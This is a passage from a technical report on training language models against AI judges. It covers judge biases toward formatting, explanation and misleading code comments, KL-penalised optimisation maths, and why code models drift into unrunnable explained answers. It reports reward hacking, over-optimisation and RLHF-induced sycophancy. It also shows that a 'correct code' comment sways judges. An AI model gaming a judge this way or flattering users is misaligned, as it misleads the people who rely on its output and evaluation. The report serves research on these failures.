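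Scores on GSM8K, the mathematics benchmark, rose somewhat in the basic run but not in the hybrid run, even though the hybrid run's mathematics labels were far better. Scores on HumanEval, the code benchmark, held up longer in the hybrid run, although the judge labelled code the same way in both. Li and colleagues suggest that better labels may not directly improve a particular skill but do keep the model more stable overall.

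### How labels for other tasks might protect code

One possible explanation is that all the tasks share a single reward model. Suppose four of the nine answers to a mathematics problem are correct. The 36 pairs then divide up as follows:

| Type of pair | Number | Basic run | Hybrid run |
|---|---|---|---|
| One correct, one wrong | 20 | Judge's overall scores | Correct answer wins |
| Both wrong | 10 | Judge's overall scores | No training signal |
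| Both correct | 6 | Judge's overall scores | Judge's view of the reasoning |

A preference for detail can influence all 36 labels in the basic run but only six in the hybrid run. Training on many problems labeled the hybrid way therefore gives the reward model less evidence that detail is a sign of quality. Since the same network also scores code, it may give explanations less weight there too. Adding them during PPO would then earn less reward.

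The human ratings offer some support for this. The hybrid model's win ratio on code was 52.5%, compared with 62.5% for the basic model, which fits with its code answers having changed less in style. But the hybrid model still tended to explain its answers. For the haircut problem, it showed how it had calculated the tip, just as the basic model did. The rule for two correct answers may even encourage this, since the judge can only reward reasoning that appears in the answer.

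The hybrid run may also have been changing in the same way as the basic run, but more slowly. Its reward rose a little less, especially for mathematics and multiple choice, where a more attractive style no longer increased the reward as much. If the model had changed less by any given step, its format would have lasted longer even without any special protection for code. The later decline fits this explanation. Comparing the two runs at the same KL divergence from the starting model would be a better test than comparing them at the same step.

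The 1,000 harmful prompts are another difference between the runs. Li and colleagues trained a version with the new helpfulness labels but without those prompts, and its best checkpoint had the same HumanEval score, 31.70%. The extra prompts therefore weren't needed to reach that score, but this result doesn't show when the decline would have started without them. The paper also describes only one run of each kind. Reinforcement learning results can vary with the random seed, and with tests only every 120 steps, it would take several more runs to show that the delay was real.

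### Whether the training prompts included code

If the 18,500 training prompts included programming tasks, the judge could have rewarded explained code directly. Otherwise, the model must have learned the habit of explaining from other kinds of question and carried it over to code. The paper's description of the data doesn't name code as a category. It lists open questions, mathematics, multiple choice, logical inference between sentences, reading comprehension and refusals of harmful requests, and then ends with "and so on".

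At least two of the prompt sources have versions that contain code. In *Chinese Open Instruction Generalist*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2023) collected around 200,000 Chinese training examples, including some based on LeetCode, a website of programming exercises. Another source was the training data for MOSS, a Chinese chatbot. In one release, *moss-003-sft-data*, 198,079 of the 1,074,551 conversations (18%) are about code. Li and colleagues don't specify which release they used, and it is unclear whether their sample included any programming tasks.

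If the judge's labels for code caused the problem, a developer could avoid it by correcting those labels or leaving code out of preference training. If the habit spread from other tasks, leaving code out would not help. The hybrid run is weak evidence that it spread, because changing the labels for mathematics and multiple choice seems to have affected code.

### Whether a stronger judge would have helped

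By 2026 standards, gpt-3.5-turbo is a weak judge. GPT-4 did a little better in tests by Wang and colleagues, matching the human majority 62.5% of the time, versus 58.7% for ChatGPT under the same procedure. Li and colleagues expected that switching to GPT-4, the most capable model at the time, would only partly solve their problems, because no AI judge could check every detail of an answer.

Some later judges still have the older weaknesses. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini favoured whichever answer came first on 21 of 29 questions. GPT-4.1-mini did so on 17, which is within the range of chance. Judging each pair in both orders, as the Tencent team did, largely cancels this bias. It does not correct a preference for explanation, because that preference favours the same answer in either position.

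Judging correctness better would not have been enough either. Both answers to the `has_close_elements` problem contain the same correct loops, so a judge that never made a mistake about code would rate them equally accurate and choose between them using the other criteria. It would prefer the bare function only if it detected the ban on explanations and gave that ban more weight than the extra detail.

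Li and colleagues propose extending the hybrid method to code by having an AI write unit tests and then comparing the explanations separately, but they didn't try it. The tests would penalise added prose only if they ran each answer as the model wrote it. If the harness extracted the code first, both `has_close_elements` answers would pass, and the comparison of explanations would again favour the answer with added prose, which the prompt had ruled out.

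## What AI judges reward

Li and colleagues partly blamed their model's decline on a judge that scored detailed, attractive answers too highly. Their data can't isolate that preference, because a detailed answer usually differs from a short one in several ways and may also be better. Other researchers have tested judges more directly by changing an answer's presentation while keeping its content the same.

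### Formats that win comparisons

*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) compares the length and formatting of preferred and rejected answers in existing data. In about 50,000 comparisons from LMSYS's Chatbot Arena, users chose between two models' answers. In another 170,000 from the AlpacaEval benchmark, GPT-4 compared other models' answers with its own. The answers people preferred averaged 192 words, against 160 for those they rejected, and 39% contained a list, against 32%. The gaps were wider for GPT-4, whose preferred answers averaged 325 words, against 239, and contained a list in 62% of cases, against 50%. Bold text appeared in 43% of the answers GPT-4 preferred and 17% of those it rejected, compared with 8% and 5% for people.

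These counts don't show that formatting caused the preference, since a stronger model might write better answers and also use more bold text. Zhang and colleagues therefore removed a particular format from answers that contained it, creating 200 pairs per format with otherwise identical text. A judge that ignored formatting would prefer the formatted version 50% of the time, counting a tie as half a win. The table gives results for GPT-4 Turbo and three open models: Skywork-Critic, which writes out its judgments, and two reward models.

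| Format | GPT-4 Turbo | Skywork-Critic | FsfairX | OffsetBias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 89.5% | 99.3% | 95.5% | 77.5% |
| List | 75.8% | 88.8% | 68.5% | 84.0% |
| Emoji | 86.8% | 97.3% | 15.0% | 28.0% |
| Exclamation mark | 80.5% | 77.8% | 28.5% | 38.0% |
| Link | 87.3% | 75.0% | 64.5% | 62.0% |
| Affirmative tone | 88.8% | 85.0% | 59.5% | 30.5% |

GPT-4 Turbo favoured all six formats. The reward models' preferences were more mixed. FsfairX, for example, strongly favoured bold text but usually gave answers with emojis lower scores. OffsetBias, a version of FsfairX trained further to remove several known biases, had a weaker preference for bold text than FsfairX, but the preference for lists rose from 68.5% to 84% because the extra training didn't address formatting.

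The experiment shows that a judge can choose an answer for its appearance when the content is the same. It doesn't measure whether judges prefer code with an explanation around it, because none of the six formats is of that kind. An explanation also adds information, which gives the judge a better reason to prefer it.

The judge's instructions also seem to matter. In UltraFeedback, another dataset labelled by GPT-4, the judge rated instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness separately, and the answer with the highest average won. The gaps there were smaller, with lists in 35% of preferred answers and 28% of rejected ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the separate ratings drew attention away from format. The Tencent judge had to give a single score that included "level of details".

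### How little bias a reward model needs

Small gaps in the labels can still produce a strongly biased reward model. When Zhang and colleagues trained one on pairs from UltraFeedback, it scored the version with a list higher 92.5% of the time and the version with bold text higher 89% of the time.

They then removed every training pair that contained either format. The new reward model was almost neutral on lists, preferring them 51% of the time, and preferred bold text 57.5% of the time. Next they added a few pairs in which the two answers differed only in format and the formatted one always won. Adding list pairs equal to 0.14% of the training data raised the preference for lists to 71.5%, and adding 0.7% raised it to 77.5%. Adding 0.7% for bold text raised that preference to 88%. The dataset had 71,600 pairs before the removal, so 0.14% was at most about 100 pairs.

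The added pairs had a large effect partly because only format could explain their labels. The rest of the data contained no lists or bold text, so it had no examples of a formatted answer losing. Ordinary preference data has such examples, but the 92.5% figure shows that they don't necessarily cancel the bias.

Zhang and colleagues also trained chat models against these reward models. In one experiment, they started with Llama 3 8B Instruct, sampled five answers to each prompt, and ran DPO on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. The model already used lists and bold text often, and it used both more after training, even with the reward model that was almost neutral on lists.

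A second experiment began with a version of Llama 3 that used less formatting, and a reward model biased towards both formats. PPO and a version of DPO that repeatedly samples and labels new answers both increased the formatting more than a single round of ordinary DPO did. The repeated version of DPO added about as much formatting after 20,000 prompts as ordinary DPO did after 60,000. PPO and repeated DPO keep scoring the model's latest answers, so when the model starts to use more lists, the reward model rewards more of them.

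The paper measured how often formats appeared in responses to general chat requests. It did not measure whether the user had ruled those formats out, so the trained models may have adopted a new default without becoming worse at following explicit instructions.

### Comments that change a verdict on code

Code offers a stricter test of a judge, because changing a comment or a variable name doesn't affect what a program does. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) collected 200 beginner-level contest problems in each of five languages: C++, Python, Java, JavaScript and Go. Each problem came with one correct and one incorrect human solution. They removed the original comments and asked six AI judges whether each program was correct. Then they made one of six superficial changes and asked again:

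- a comment reading "correct code"
- a comment implying that an expert wrote the program
- a comment implying that a beginner wrote it
- comments describing a different task
- variable names replaced by random strings of 24 letters
- an extra function that the program never calls

The "correct code" comment had the largest effect in the judges' favour. This table gives the share of incorrect Python programs that four of the judges accepted, calculated from their accuracy on those programs:

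| Judge | Original program | With "correct code" comment | With random variable names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36.9% | 49.0% | 44.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 36.5% | 48.2% | 48.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.3% | 34.7% | 31.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.5% | 41.9% | 18.1% |

The differences between columns are net changes. GPT-4o accepted about 12 more incorrect programs per hundred after the comment was added, but more than 12 verdicts may have changed if some switched from accept to reject. The judges also accepted more of the correct programs, so the comment made them more lenient in general. Comments describing the wrong task made them harsher. GPT-4o's acceptance of correct Java programs fell from 86.5% to 59.8%.

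Random variable names usually made the judges more favourable, even though they would make a program harder for a person to read. Adding one unused function had no consistent effect, but adding eight raised the share of incorrect Python programs that Gemini accepted from 36.5% to 53%. Those programs were also more than five times as long, so the experiment can't separate the effect of apparent complexity from that of length.

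Larger judges weren't reliably harder to sway. Misleading task comments shifted GPT-4o's accuracy by an average of 20.8 percentage points and GPT-4o-mini's by 16.1. The larger Llama model was also more affected by these comments than the smaller one (19.1 points against 11.7), but slightly less affected by the phrase "correct code" (24.7 against 28.7). Asking Gemini to write test cases before judging reduced some of these effects, but also lowered its accuracy on unchanged programs from 71.6% to 66.8%.

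Chat models often surround code with sentences that resemble the comments in this study. "It takes two arguments and returns their sum" is a claim to the judge that the function does what the user wanted. Moon and colleagues put their claims inside the program, so they did not test whether the same claim has the same effect in the surrounding prose. If it does, explanation could raise an answer's score in two ways, by adding detail and by making the code seem more likely to be correct.

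### Judges compared with tests and people

A judge that could reliably recognise working code would have less need to rely on appearances. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025) compared eight judges' assessments with unit test results for about 2,700 Java and Python functions. They first discarded problems with unreliable tests, including nine Java problems whose tests an empty function could pass.

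GPT-4-turbo was the best judge overall, but it accepted 50% of the incorrect Java functions along with 72% of the correct ones. For Python, it accepted 35% of the incorrect functions and only 46% of the correct ones. Crupi and colleagues measured its agreement with the tests using Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, and found 0.21 for Java and 0.10 for Python. The judges saw only a description and the function, so missing context from the rest of the project may explain some of the errors.

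Crupi and colleagues ran into the formatting problem while preparing the data for the same study. The models that wrote the functions rarely returned only the function, even when told to, and often added explanations or alternative versions. The researchers extracted the first function from each answer before passing it to the judges, so their results measure how well judges assess bare code, with no prose to influence the verdict.

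Automatic judges look better on some tasks when their scores are compared with human ratings. In *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) scored 450 model answers by hand, covering code translation, code generation and code summaries, and tested a range of automatic judges. The best judges' scores correlated with the human scores at 0.81 for translation and 0.69 for generation, where 1 would be a perfect linear match.

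The judges did much worse at choosing between two answers, the form preference labels usually take. GPT-4o agreed with the human ratings on 49% of pairs for code generation and 25% for summaries. Random guessing among a win, a loss and a tie would give 33%. When the researchers swapped the order of the two answers, GPT-4o gave the same verdict on only 13% of the code-generation pairs. Averaging over both orders, as the Tencent team did, would give the two answers in many such pairs similar scores. A consistent preference for some surface feature could then decide more of the labels.

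One instruction was to summarize what a Java method did, without extensive details. The model instead went through the method step by step, naming internal objects and describing its error handling and debug output. Human raters gave this summary an average of 2.75 out of 5. GPT-4o gave it a 5, and its written evaluation praised it for describing the code "without being verbose".

The judge had apparently counted every added detail as essential. Wang and colleagues chose this example to illustrate a failure, so it doesn't show how often such mistakes happen. However, GPT-4o's poor results on summaries in general suggest that this mistake wasn't isolated.

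### Correct code that judges reject

The judges in these studies often accepted bad code, but a judge can also be too strict. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave five models a correct solution and a deliberately broken one for each of more than 700 programming tasks, including the 164 in HumanEval. In the first of three prompts, they asked only whether the code met the requirement. In the second they also asked for an explanation, and in the third they asked for an explanation and a corrected program.

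With the first prompt, GPT-4o rejected 43 of the 164 correct HumanEval solutions (26.2%). The rate rose to 58.5% when it had to explain its verdict and 73.2% when it also had to offer a fix. Across the three prompts, the number of broken solutions it accepted fell from four to none. The prompts asked for the verdict before the explanation, so reasoning written afterwards can't have changed it. The request for an explanation or a fix seems by itself to have made the model more likely to report a fault.

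The other models reacted less consistently. Claude Sonnet 4.5's false rejection rate on HumanEval rose from 26.2% to 36.0% between the first and third prompts. For Mistral Small 3.1, asking for an explanation lowered the rate from 35.9% to 31.1%, but asking for a fix raised it to 48.8%.

Jin and Chen classified the reasons behind 4,190 false rejections. Nearly half were claims that the program's logic was wrong. Most of the rest were requirements that the task didn't contain, imagined errors at boundary values, and misreadings of the task. Complaints about style or speed were rare. The judges mostly made mistakes in assessing correctness, which is a different problem from preferring attractive answers.

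GPT-4o accepted over a third of the incorrect Python programs in Moon and colleagues' study, but only 2.4% of the broken HumanEval solutions when given Jin and Chen's simplest prompt. The two studies used different programs and prompts, so neither figure is a general error rate for GPT-4o. A developer would need to measure a judge's errors using the kind of code and the prompt planned for training.

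If wrong rejections affect bare and explained functions equally often, they add noise to preference training without favouring either form. A preference for explanation, however, favours explained functions.

### Whether judges notice a broken instruction

For a prompt that forbids explanation, what matters is whether judges change their preference when the instructions change.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) includes a similar test. One of the benchmark's six categories covers precise instructions. Each of its 160 prompts is a real user's request with an added constraint, such as "Answer without the letter u". The judge sees four answers, only one of which obeys the constraint according to a checking program. The researchers also checked by hand that obeying the constraint hadn't made that answer worse in other ways. Random guessing would pick the right answer 25%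 of the time.

The best reward model in the test, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, chose correctly on 66.3% of the prompts with precise instructions. It scored 96.7% in the safety category, which tests how well a judge identifies requests that a model should refuse. Precise instructions were the hardest category for all 21 top-ranked models, and 14 of them scored below 50%. General-purpose models acting as judges also had difficulty with this category. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 61.9% and Claude Opus 4 scored 41.9%.

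Preference labels usually compare two answers, which is easier than finding one good answer among four. A rough conversion assumes that the judge prefers the obedient answer to each of the others at odds of w to 1. The obedient answer then wins a pair with probability w/(w + 1) and comes first of four with probability w/(w + 3). On that assumption, the best reward model's score of 66.3% corresponds to labeling about 86% of pairs correctly, and a score of 41.9% to about 68%.

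*RLAR* (Feng, Wang et al., 2026) tested leading reward models on a sample of 400 RewardBench 2 items and found an even wider gap between the categories. The best model overall passed 57% of the precise-instruction items and 97% of the safety items. The percentages imply that there were only 42 precise-instruction items, of which it passed 24. The passing rule was also stricter than the benchmark's own. The four answers' scores were converted into shares that add up to 1, and the right answer needed more than half, so scoring highest wasn't always enough. Choosing the best of 50 reward models for each item in hindsight would have raised the precise-instruction pass rate to only 76%, so all 50 failed on about ten of the 42 items.

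Newer judges do better on these older tests. In *IF-RewardBench*, Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026) found that scores were approaching the ceiling on LLMBar, a 2024 test with 419 human-labelled pairs, and on the instruction-following part of RewardBench 2, which they split into pairs. They therefore built a harder benchmark of 842 prompts, with an average of more than five constraints and about seven answers per prompt.

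Human annotators decided whether each answer met each constraint, except where a checking program was available. One answer ranks above another only if it meets every constraint the other meets and at least one more. All the answers to a prompt come from the same model, which limits differences in style that might sway a judge.

Wen and colleagues scored the judges' rankings with Kendall's correlation, which is 1 for a perfect match, 0 for no relationship and −1 for a reversed order. Some judges worked through a checklist of the constraints, while others compared whole answers without one:

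| Judge | With a checklist | Without a checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.755 | Not tested |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.609 | Not reported |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.572 | 0.513 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.519 | 0.456 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.422 | 0.270 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.395 | 0.288 |
| Best dedicated reward model | Not applicable | 0.133 |

All the judges tested both with and without a checklist did better with one. Without it, a judge has to find the constraints in the prompt and apply them while also comparing the answers. The dedicated reward models did worst. Even if an AI judge detects a broken instruction, a reward model trained on its labels may not learn to.

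The judges were also better at confirming that an answer met a constraint than at spotting a violation. Gemini 3 Pro's F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.909 for constraints the answer met and 0.681 for those it broke. Judges did worse when instructions were in a system prompt, where a developer sets rules for a whole conversation. Without a checklist, GPT-5 mini's correlation was 0.521 for ordinary single requests and 0.410 for system prompts. A coding tool's system prompt might include "return only the code".

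The judges may do better with that instruction, because they generally handled numerical and format constraints better than those about style or social situation, and a ban on text outside the code is fairly explicit.

None of these studies reports separate results for prompts that ask for code and forbid explanation. To test this directly, a researcher could show a judge the bare adding function and the explained version, with and without the instruction to return only code. Suppose the explained version won 75% of comparisons without the instruction and 40% with it. The instruction would clearly have changed the judge's choices, but the judge would still have mislabeled 40% of the pairs it saw with the instruction.

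### From a judge's mistakes to a trained model

A biased judge makes the training signal wrong, but the trained model may not change in the way the bias suggests. Malik and colleagues tested how well a reward model's score on RewardBench 2 predicts its usefulness. They had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 answers to prompts from seven benchmarks, including HumanEval+. The quality of the chosen answers had a correlation of 0.87 with the RewardBench 2 scores. In this setup the reward model only selects from existing answers, so its mistakes directly affect the result.

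PPO results were much less predictable. Malik and colleagues used 17 of the reward models to train the same starting model, which had an average score of 54.1 on nine benchmarks. Reward models with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 produced similarly good results, close to the 60.3 of a comparable model trained with DPO. Some of the highest-scoring reward models produced worse results. These reward models had started from a different fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 than the model in training, or had learned from a different set of prompts than the one used for PPO. Malik and colleagues conclude that accuracy on RewardBench 2 is necessary but not sufficient for good PPO training.

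Those averages could hide a change in format, and *RLAR* describes training runs in which models lost a required answer format. Whether a judge's preference causes such a change also depends on the answers the model produces during training. If the model always returns bare code, even a judge that strongly favours explanations has none to reward.

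## How a mild preference can take over the output

Training on feedback from a judge that only slightly prefers explained code can still produce a model that explains its code nearly every time. This can happen even when training works as intended, because of how a reward model turns preferences into scores and how reinforcement learning with a KL penalty uses those scores.

### From a preference to a reward gap

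Reward models usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula that links the scores of two answers, r(A) and r(B), to the chance that a judge prefers A:

P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding five points to both leaves the probability unchanged. Rearranging the formula gives that difference, the reward gap:

r(A) − r(B) = ln(P / (1 − P))

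If the judge has no preference, P is 50% and the gap is 0. If it prefers the explained answer 62.5% of the time, the gap is ln(0.625/0.375), or about 0.51. At 90%, the gap is about 2.2.

### The optimum under a KL penalty

PPO tries to maximise the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model. Rafailov and colleagues begin their derivation of DPO with the model that would achieve this goal exactly:

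π_new(y | x) = π_old(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

- x is the prompt and y is one possible answer.
- π_old(y | x) is the probability that the starting model gives that answer.
- π_new(y | x) is its probability after ideal training.
- r(x, y) is the reward model's score for the answer.
- β is the weight of the KL penalty.
- Z(x) is a single number for each prompt that makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

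The exponential comes from the penalty, which subtracts β × ln(π_new/π_old) from each answer's reward. At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the total, so the reward minus the penalty must be the same for every answer. Solving for π_new gives the formula. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) shows the algebra.

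For two answers to the same prompt, Z(x) cancels out:

new odds = old odds × exp(reward gap / β)

The gap is inside an exponential and β divides it, so a small gap can have a huge effect when β is small.

### A worked example

Suppose the starting model gives bare code 95% of the time and explained code 5% of the time, and the judge prefers the explained answer 62.5% of the time. That last figure matches the human raters' win ratio on code in the Tencent study, which doesn't report how often its judge preferred explanations. The starting odds of an explained answer are 5/95, or about 0.053. At β = 0.1, training multiplies those odds by exp(5.1), or about 165, which gives 8.7 explained answers for every bare one.

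| β | Odds of explanation multiplied by | Bare code after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 | 92% |
| 0.5 | 2.8 | 87% |
| 0.1 | 165 | 10% |
| 0.05 | 27,000 | 0.07% |

The judge's preference is the same in every row. In the lower rows, the KL penalty doesn't stop the model from changing its habit because the change can add only a limited amount of KL divergence. A model that always explained would have a KL divergence of ln(20), or about 3.0, from the starting model, and its average reward would be 0.49 higher. The penalty would be 3.0 at β = 1, far more than the gain, but only 0.3 at β = 0.1.

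*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) shows that KL-penalised training doesn't generally reproduce the judge's preferences. With two answers and this gap, the trained model matches the judge by explaining 62.5% of the time if the starting model is evenly split and β is 1. The paper calls the extreme case, in which a minority preference almost disappears, "preference collapse".

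Low values of β are common, at least where a program checks the answers. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) gives 0.04 as typical for such training and describes β = 1 as far above that. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) reports a decline from 0.04 to 0.001, with several cases using no penalty at all. It attributes the decline to rule-based rewards, which give the model no learned scorer to exploit. Its own training, which had no reference answers, used 0.05.

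These values don't transfer directly to the table, because β matters only relative to the size of the rewards. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. The Tencent team limited rewards to between −10 and 10, which would leave a gap of 0.51 unchanged, but their run can't be placed in the table without their β.

A better optimiser wouldn't prevent the switch. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) argues that a narrow range of outputs is often the correct solution to the training objective.

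The gap can also favour short answers. In an example from *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), a reward model scored "Rome" higher as an answer to "What is the capital of Italy?" than either "It is Rome" or a version with a correct fact added. This was one question and one reward model. If a reward model likewise scored bare code 0.51 higher, training at β = 0.1 would raise the share of bare code answers from 95% to 99.97%.

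### Objective mismatch

Suppose the code in the example is correct 70% of the time, with or without an explanation, and any explanation stops it from running. At β = 0.1, training would have these effects:

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's win rate against the starting model | 50% | 61% |
| Strict score | 66.5% | 7% |
| Extracted score | 70% | 70% |

Nearly all the answers fail to run, even though the reward model has learned the judge's preference perfectly and training has found the exact optimum. *The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) calls this kind of divergence between reward and downstream scores "objective mismatch". The term comes from an older branch of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to predict its environment and uses the predictions to choose actions. There, the most accurate predictor doesn't always lead to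 the best actions.

Lambert and Calandra identify three places where developers can wrongly assume that success carries over: between the reward model and the trained model, between the reward model and the final tests, and between the trained model and those tests. They criticise the common practice of treating a rising reward as proof that the model is improving. In the example, the link between the reward model and the final test fails.

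The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a related problem, over-optimisation, in which the reward keeps rising under heavy training while real quality levels off and then declines, sometimes before the model has been through the data once. In the code example, the strict score has no early period of improvement, because every increase in the share of explained answers lowers it.

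### When the prompt says "code only"

An explicit instruction to return only code helps only if it changes the reward. Suppose the judge does penalise violations, so that on prompts with the instruction the explained answer scores 2 units below the bare one. Suppose also that the reward model ignores the instruction and learns one average gap for all code prompts. If a share f of the training prompts includes the instruction, the average gap is:

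0.51 × (1 − f) − 2 × f

The average preference for explanation reaches zero when f, the share of prompts that forbid explanation, is 0.51/2.51, or about 20%. Below that share, the average still favours explanation, and the reward model will apply that preference even to the prompts that forbid it.

The real threshold would probably be a little higher, because reward models are trained on verdicts, not on the gaps. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that when labels depend on "hidden context", information unavailable to the reward model, Bradley–Terry training ranks answers by their average probability of winning. Voting theory calls this rule the Borda count. An instruction has the same effect as hidden context if it doesn't influence the reward model's scores. A gap of −2 means that the explained answer wins 12% of the time when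 the prompt includes the instruction, compared with 62.5% when it doesn't. The average is 50% when about 25% of the prompts include the instruction.

This table uses the averaged win rates, with the same starting model as before:

| Prompts that say "code only" | Win rate of explained answer | Learned gap | Bare code at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 62.5% | 0.51 | 10% |
| 5% | 60.0% | 0.40 | 25% |
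| 10% | 57.4% | 0.30 | 49% |
| 20% | 52.4% | 0.10 | 88% |
| 30% | 47.3% | −0.11 | 98% |

Including the instruction in even a modest share of prompts limits the damage at this β, but a lower β would undo much of the benefit. If 10% of prompts included it, the share of bare code would fall to about 5% at β = 0.05.

The starting model would probably also follow an explicit instruction more than 95% of the time. If it gave bare code 99.9% of the time, the full gap of 0.51 would reduce that rate to 86% at β = 0.1 and 4% at β = 0.05.

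Completely ignoring the prompt would be extreme for a reward model, but some come surprisingly close on other tasks. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025), deleting the question from reasoning problems generally changed the scores less than deleting parts of the solution. However, the question can often be inferred from a worked solution, whereas a ban on explanations can't be inferred from a function. *RMGAP* (2026) tests reward models on prompts written to call for a particular style, such as a precise legal definition or a casual explanation for teenagers. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B averaged 70% across four subject areas, so it used the stated preference, but far from reliably.

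If the reward model instead accounts for the instruction and learns the gap of −2, bare code rises to 99.3% on "code only" prompts even at β = 1, and explained answers almost disappear at β = 0.1. On prompts without the instruction, bare code still falls to 10%. The model would pass a strict test that added the instruction but fail one that used the original HumanEval prompt, which lacks it. The Tencent prompt included a ban on explanations and the score still collapsed, so either the reward model gave the ban too little weight or training never rewarded the model for following it on code.

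### When training stops short of the optimum

The formula describes where training would end up, and real runs usually stop earlier. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derive how the odds between outcomes change during idealised training without a KL penalty. With only two kinds of answer, and a share q of them explained, their equation reduces to:

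rate of change of ln(odds of explanation) = 2 × q × (1 − q) × reward gap

At q = 5%, the log-odds grow about a fifth as fast as at 50%, because the model rarely produces the answer that gets the higher reward. Going from 5% to 10% takes longer than going from 25% to 75%, and a model that starts at 1% takes more than four times as long to reach 50% as one that starts at 5%. The regression should therefore appear after a period of little change and then develop quickly, as the Tencent model's decline did. That match is weak evidence, since many other processes would produce the same curve.

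*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for language models in general, showing that training is slow when the reward model gives similar scores to the answers the model being trained is likely to produce, however accurate those scores are. The same reward model can therefore change one model quickly and another slowly. A biased judge might do little harm in a short run on a model that almost never explains its code, but cause a collapse in a longer run or in a model that already explains some of it.

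The exact timing will differ in practice. PPO updates a whole network from a limited number of samples, so learning about one answer also affects others, and a KL penalty slows the change as the model nears the optimum.

### When rewards vary within each kind of answer

Real answers come in more than two kinds, and their scores vary, but some of this variation doesn't affect the two-answer calculation. For example, the effect of correct code cancels out if it adds the same amount to the reward with or without an explanation and is equally common in both kinds of answer.

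But a few exceptionally high scores can change the result. Suppose every bare answer scores 0, nine in ten explained answers score −0.3, and the remaining tenth score 1. Explained answers score 0.17 lower on average, so a developer might expect training to favour bare code. At β = 1 it does, slightly. At β = 0.1, the few high-scoring explanations push bare code below 1% of the output.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove the general rule in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, a study of why models learn to agree with users' mistakes. A feature becomes more common exactly when it is positively correlated with exp(r/β) among the starting model's answers. Under weak optimisation, comparing the average rewards of answers with and without the feature predicts the direction of change, but under strong optimisation the direction can reverse because the highest rewards matter most.

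The researchers also tested the prediction. For each question containing a user's mistake, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. The researchers then sampled several answers from a model and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more samples made agreement more common on questions where the average score favoured it, and less common on the others.

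Selecting the best of several samples uses only their ranking, so a small difference in score has the same effect as a large one. If a reward model always scored explained code even slightly higher than unexplained code, the highest-scoring of 16 answers from the example's starting model would be an explained one 56% of the time.

Checking the starting model's usual answers can miss the problem. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with two common answers and a third that the model gives only 2% of the time. The reward ranks the common answers correctly but gives the rare, worst answer the highest score, so strong optimisation selects it. For code, the regression would be absent at a high β or early in training and would appear only as optimisation became stronger.

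The form of the explanation matters too. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that training doesn't change the odds between two answers with the same reward. Suppose a reward model gives the same score whether the explanation is in a comment, which leaves the code runnable, or in prose around the code, which stops it from running. If the starting model uses prose nine times as often, 90% of the explained answers will still fail after training.

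### From chat prompts to code prompts

The optimum applies to each prompt separately, and only to prompts used in training. If those prompts contain no code, the formula doesn't predict what happens to code answers. Any change in those answers would have to come through the network's shared parameters. A habit of explaining might spread from general chat to code this way, but this is a hypothesis.

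Some evidence shows that habits can spread between coding tasks. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) describes training Kimi K2.7 Code on 1,700 programming tasks with reinforcement learning. The model improved by 4.7 to 20 percentage points on six outside benchmarks, including two run with software it hadn't used in training. The paper attributes the gains mainly to "a way of finishing work" rather than to new knowledge.

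*Hybrid-Gym* (2026) tests output format more directly. In one training task, a coding agent found the relevant function and wrote a plan for fixing it as a comment in the code. When the researchers changed the training examples so that the agent gave the plan in a message instead, its performance on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software problems, collapsed. The agent may have picked up a habit of replying in messages, or it may have had too little practice editing files. Both studies covered only programming, so neither shows that a habit can spread from ordinary conversation to code.

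If the habit spreads from chat to code, code answers should change even when the reinforcement learning prompts include no code, perhaps after chat answers have already become more explanatory. Otherwise, the regression should appear only when the prompts include code. A direct test would be to train two copies of the same model with the same reward model, one with code prompts and one without, and compare their strict scores throughout training.

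## Later training runs compared

The Tencent team trained a 2023 model with gpt-3.5-turbo as the judge. Later studies used newer models and much stronger judges, and code scores fell in some runs and rose in others. None of these studies reproduced the full Tencent result, in which a model wrote the same correct code as before but almost none of it ran. The closest match is in mathematics, where a model scored zero on one test because it used another test's answer format.

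### GPT-5 as the training judge

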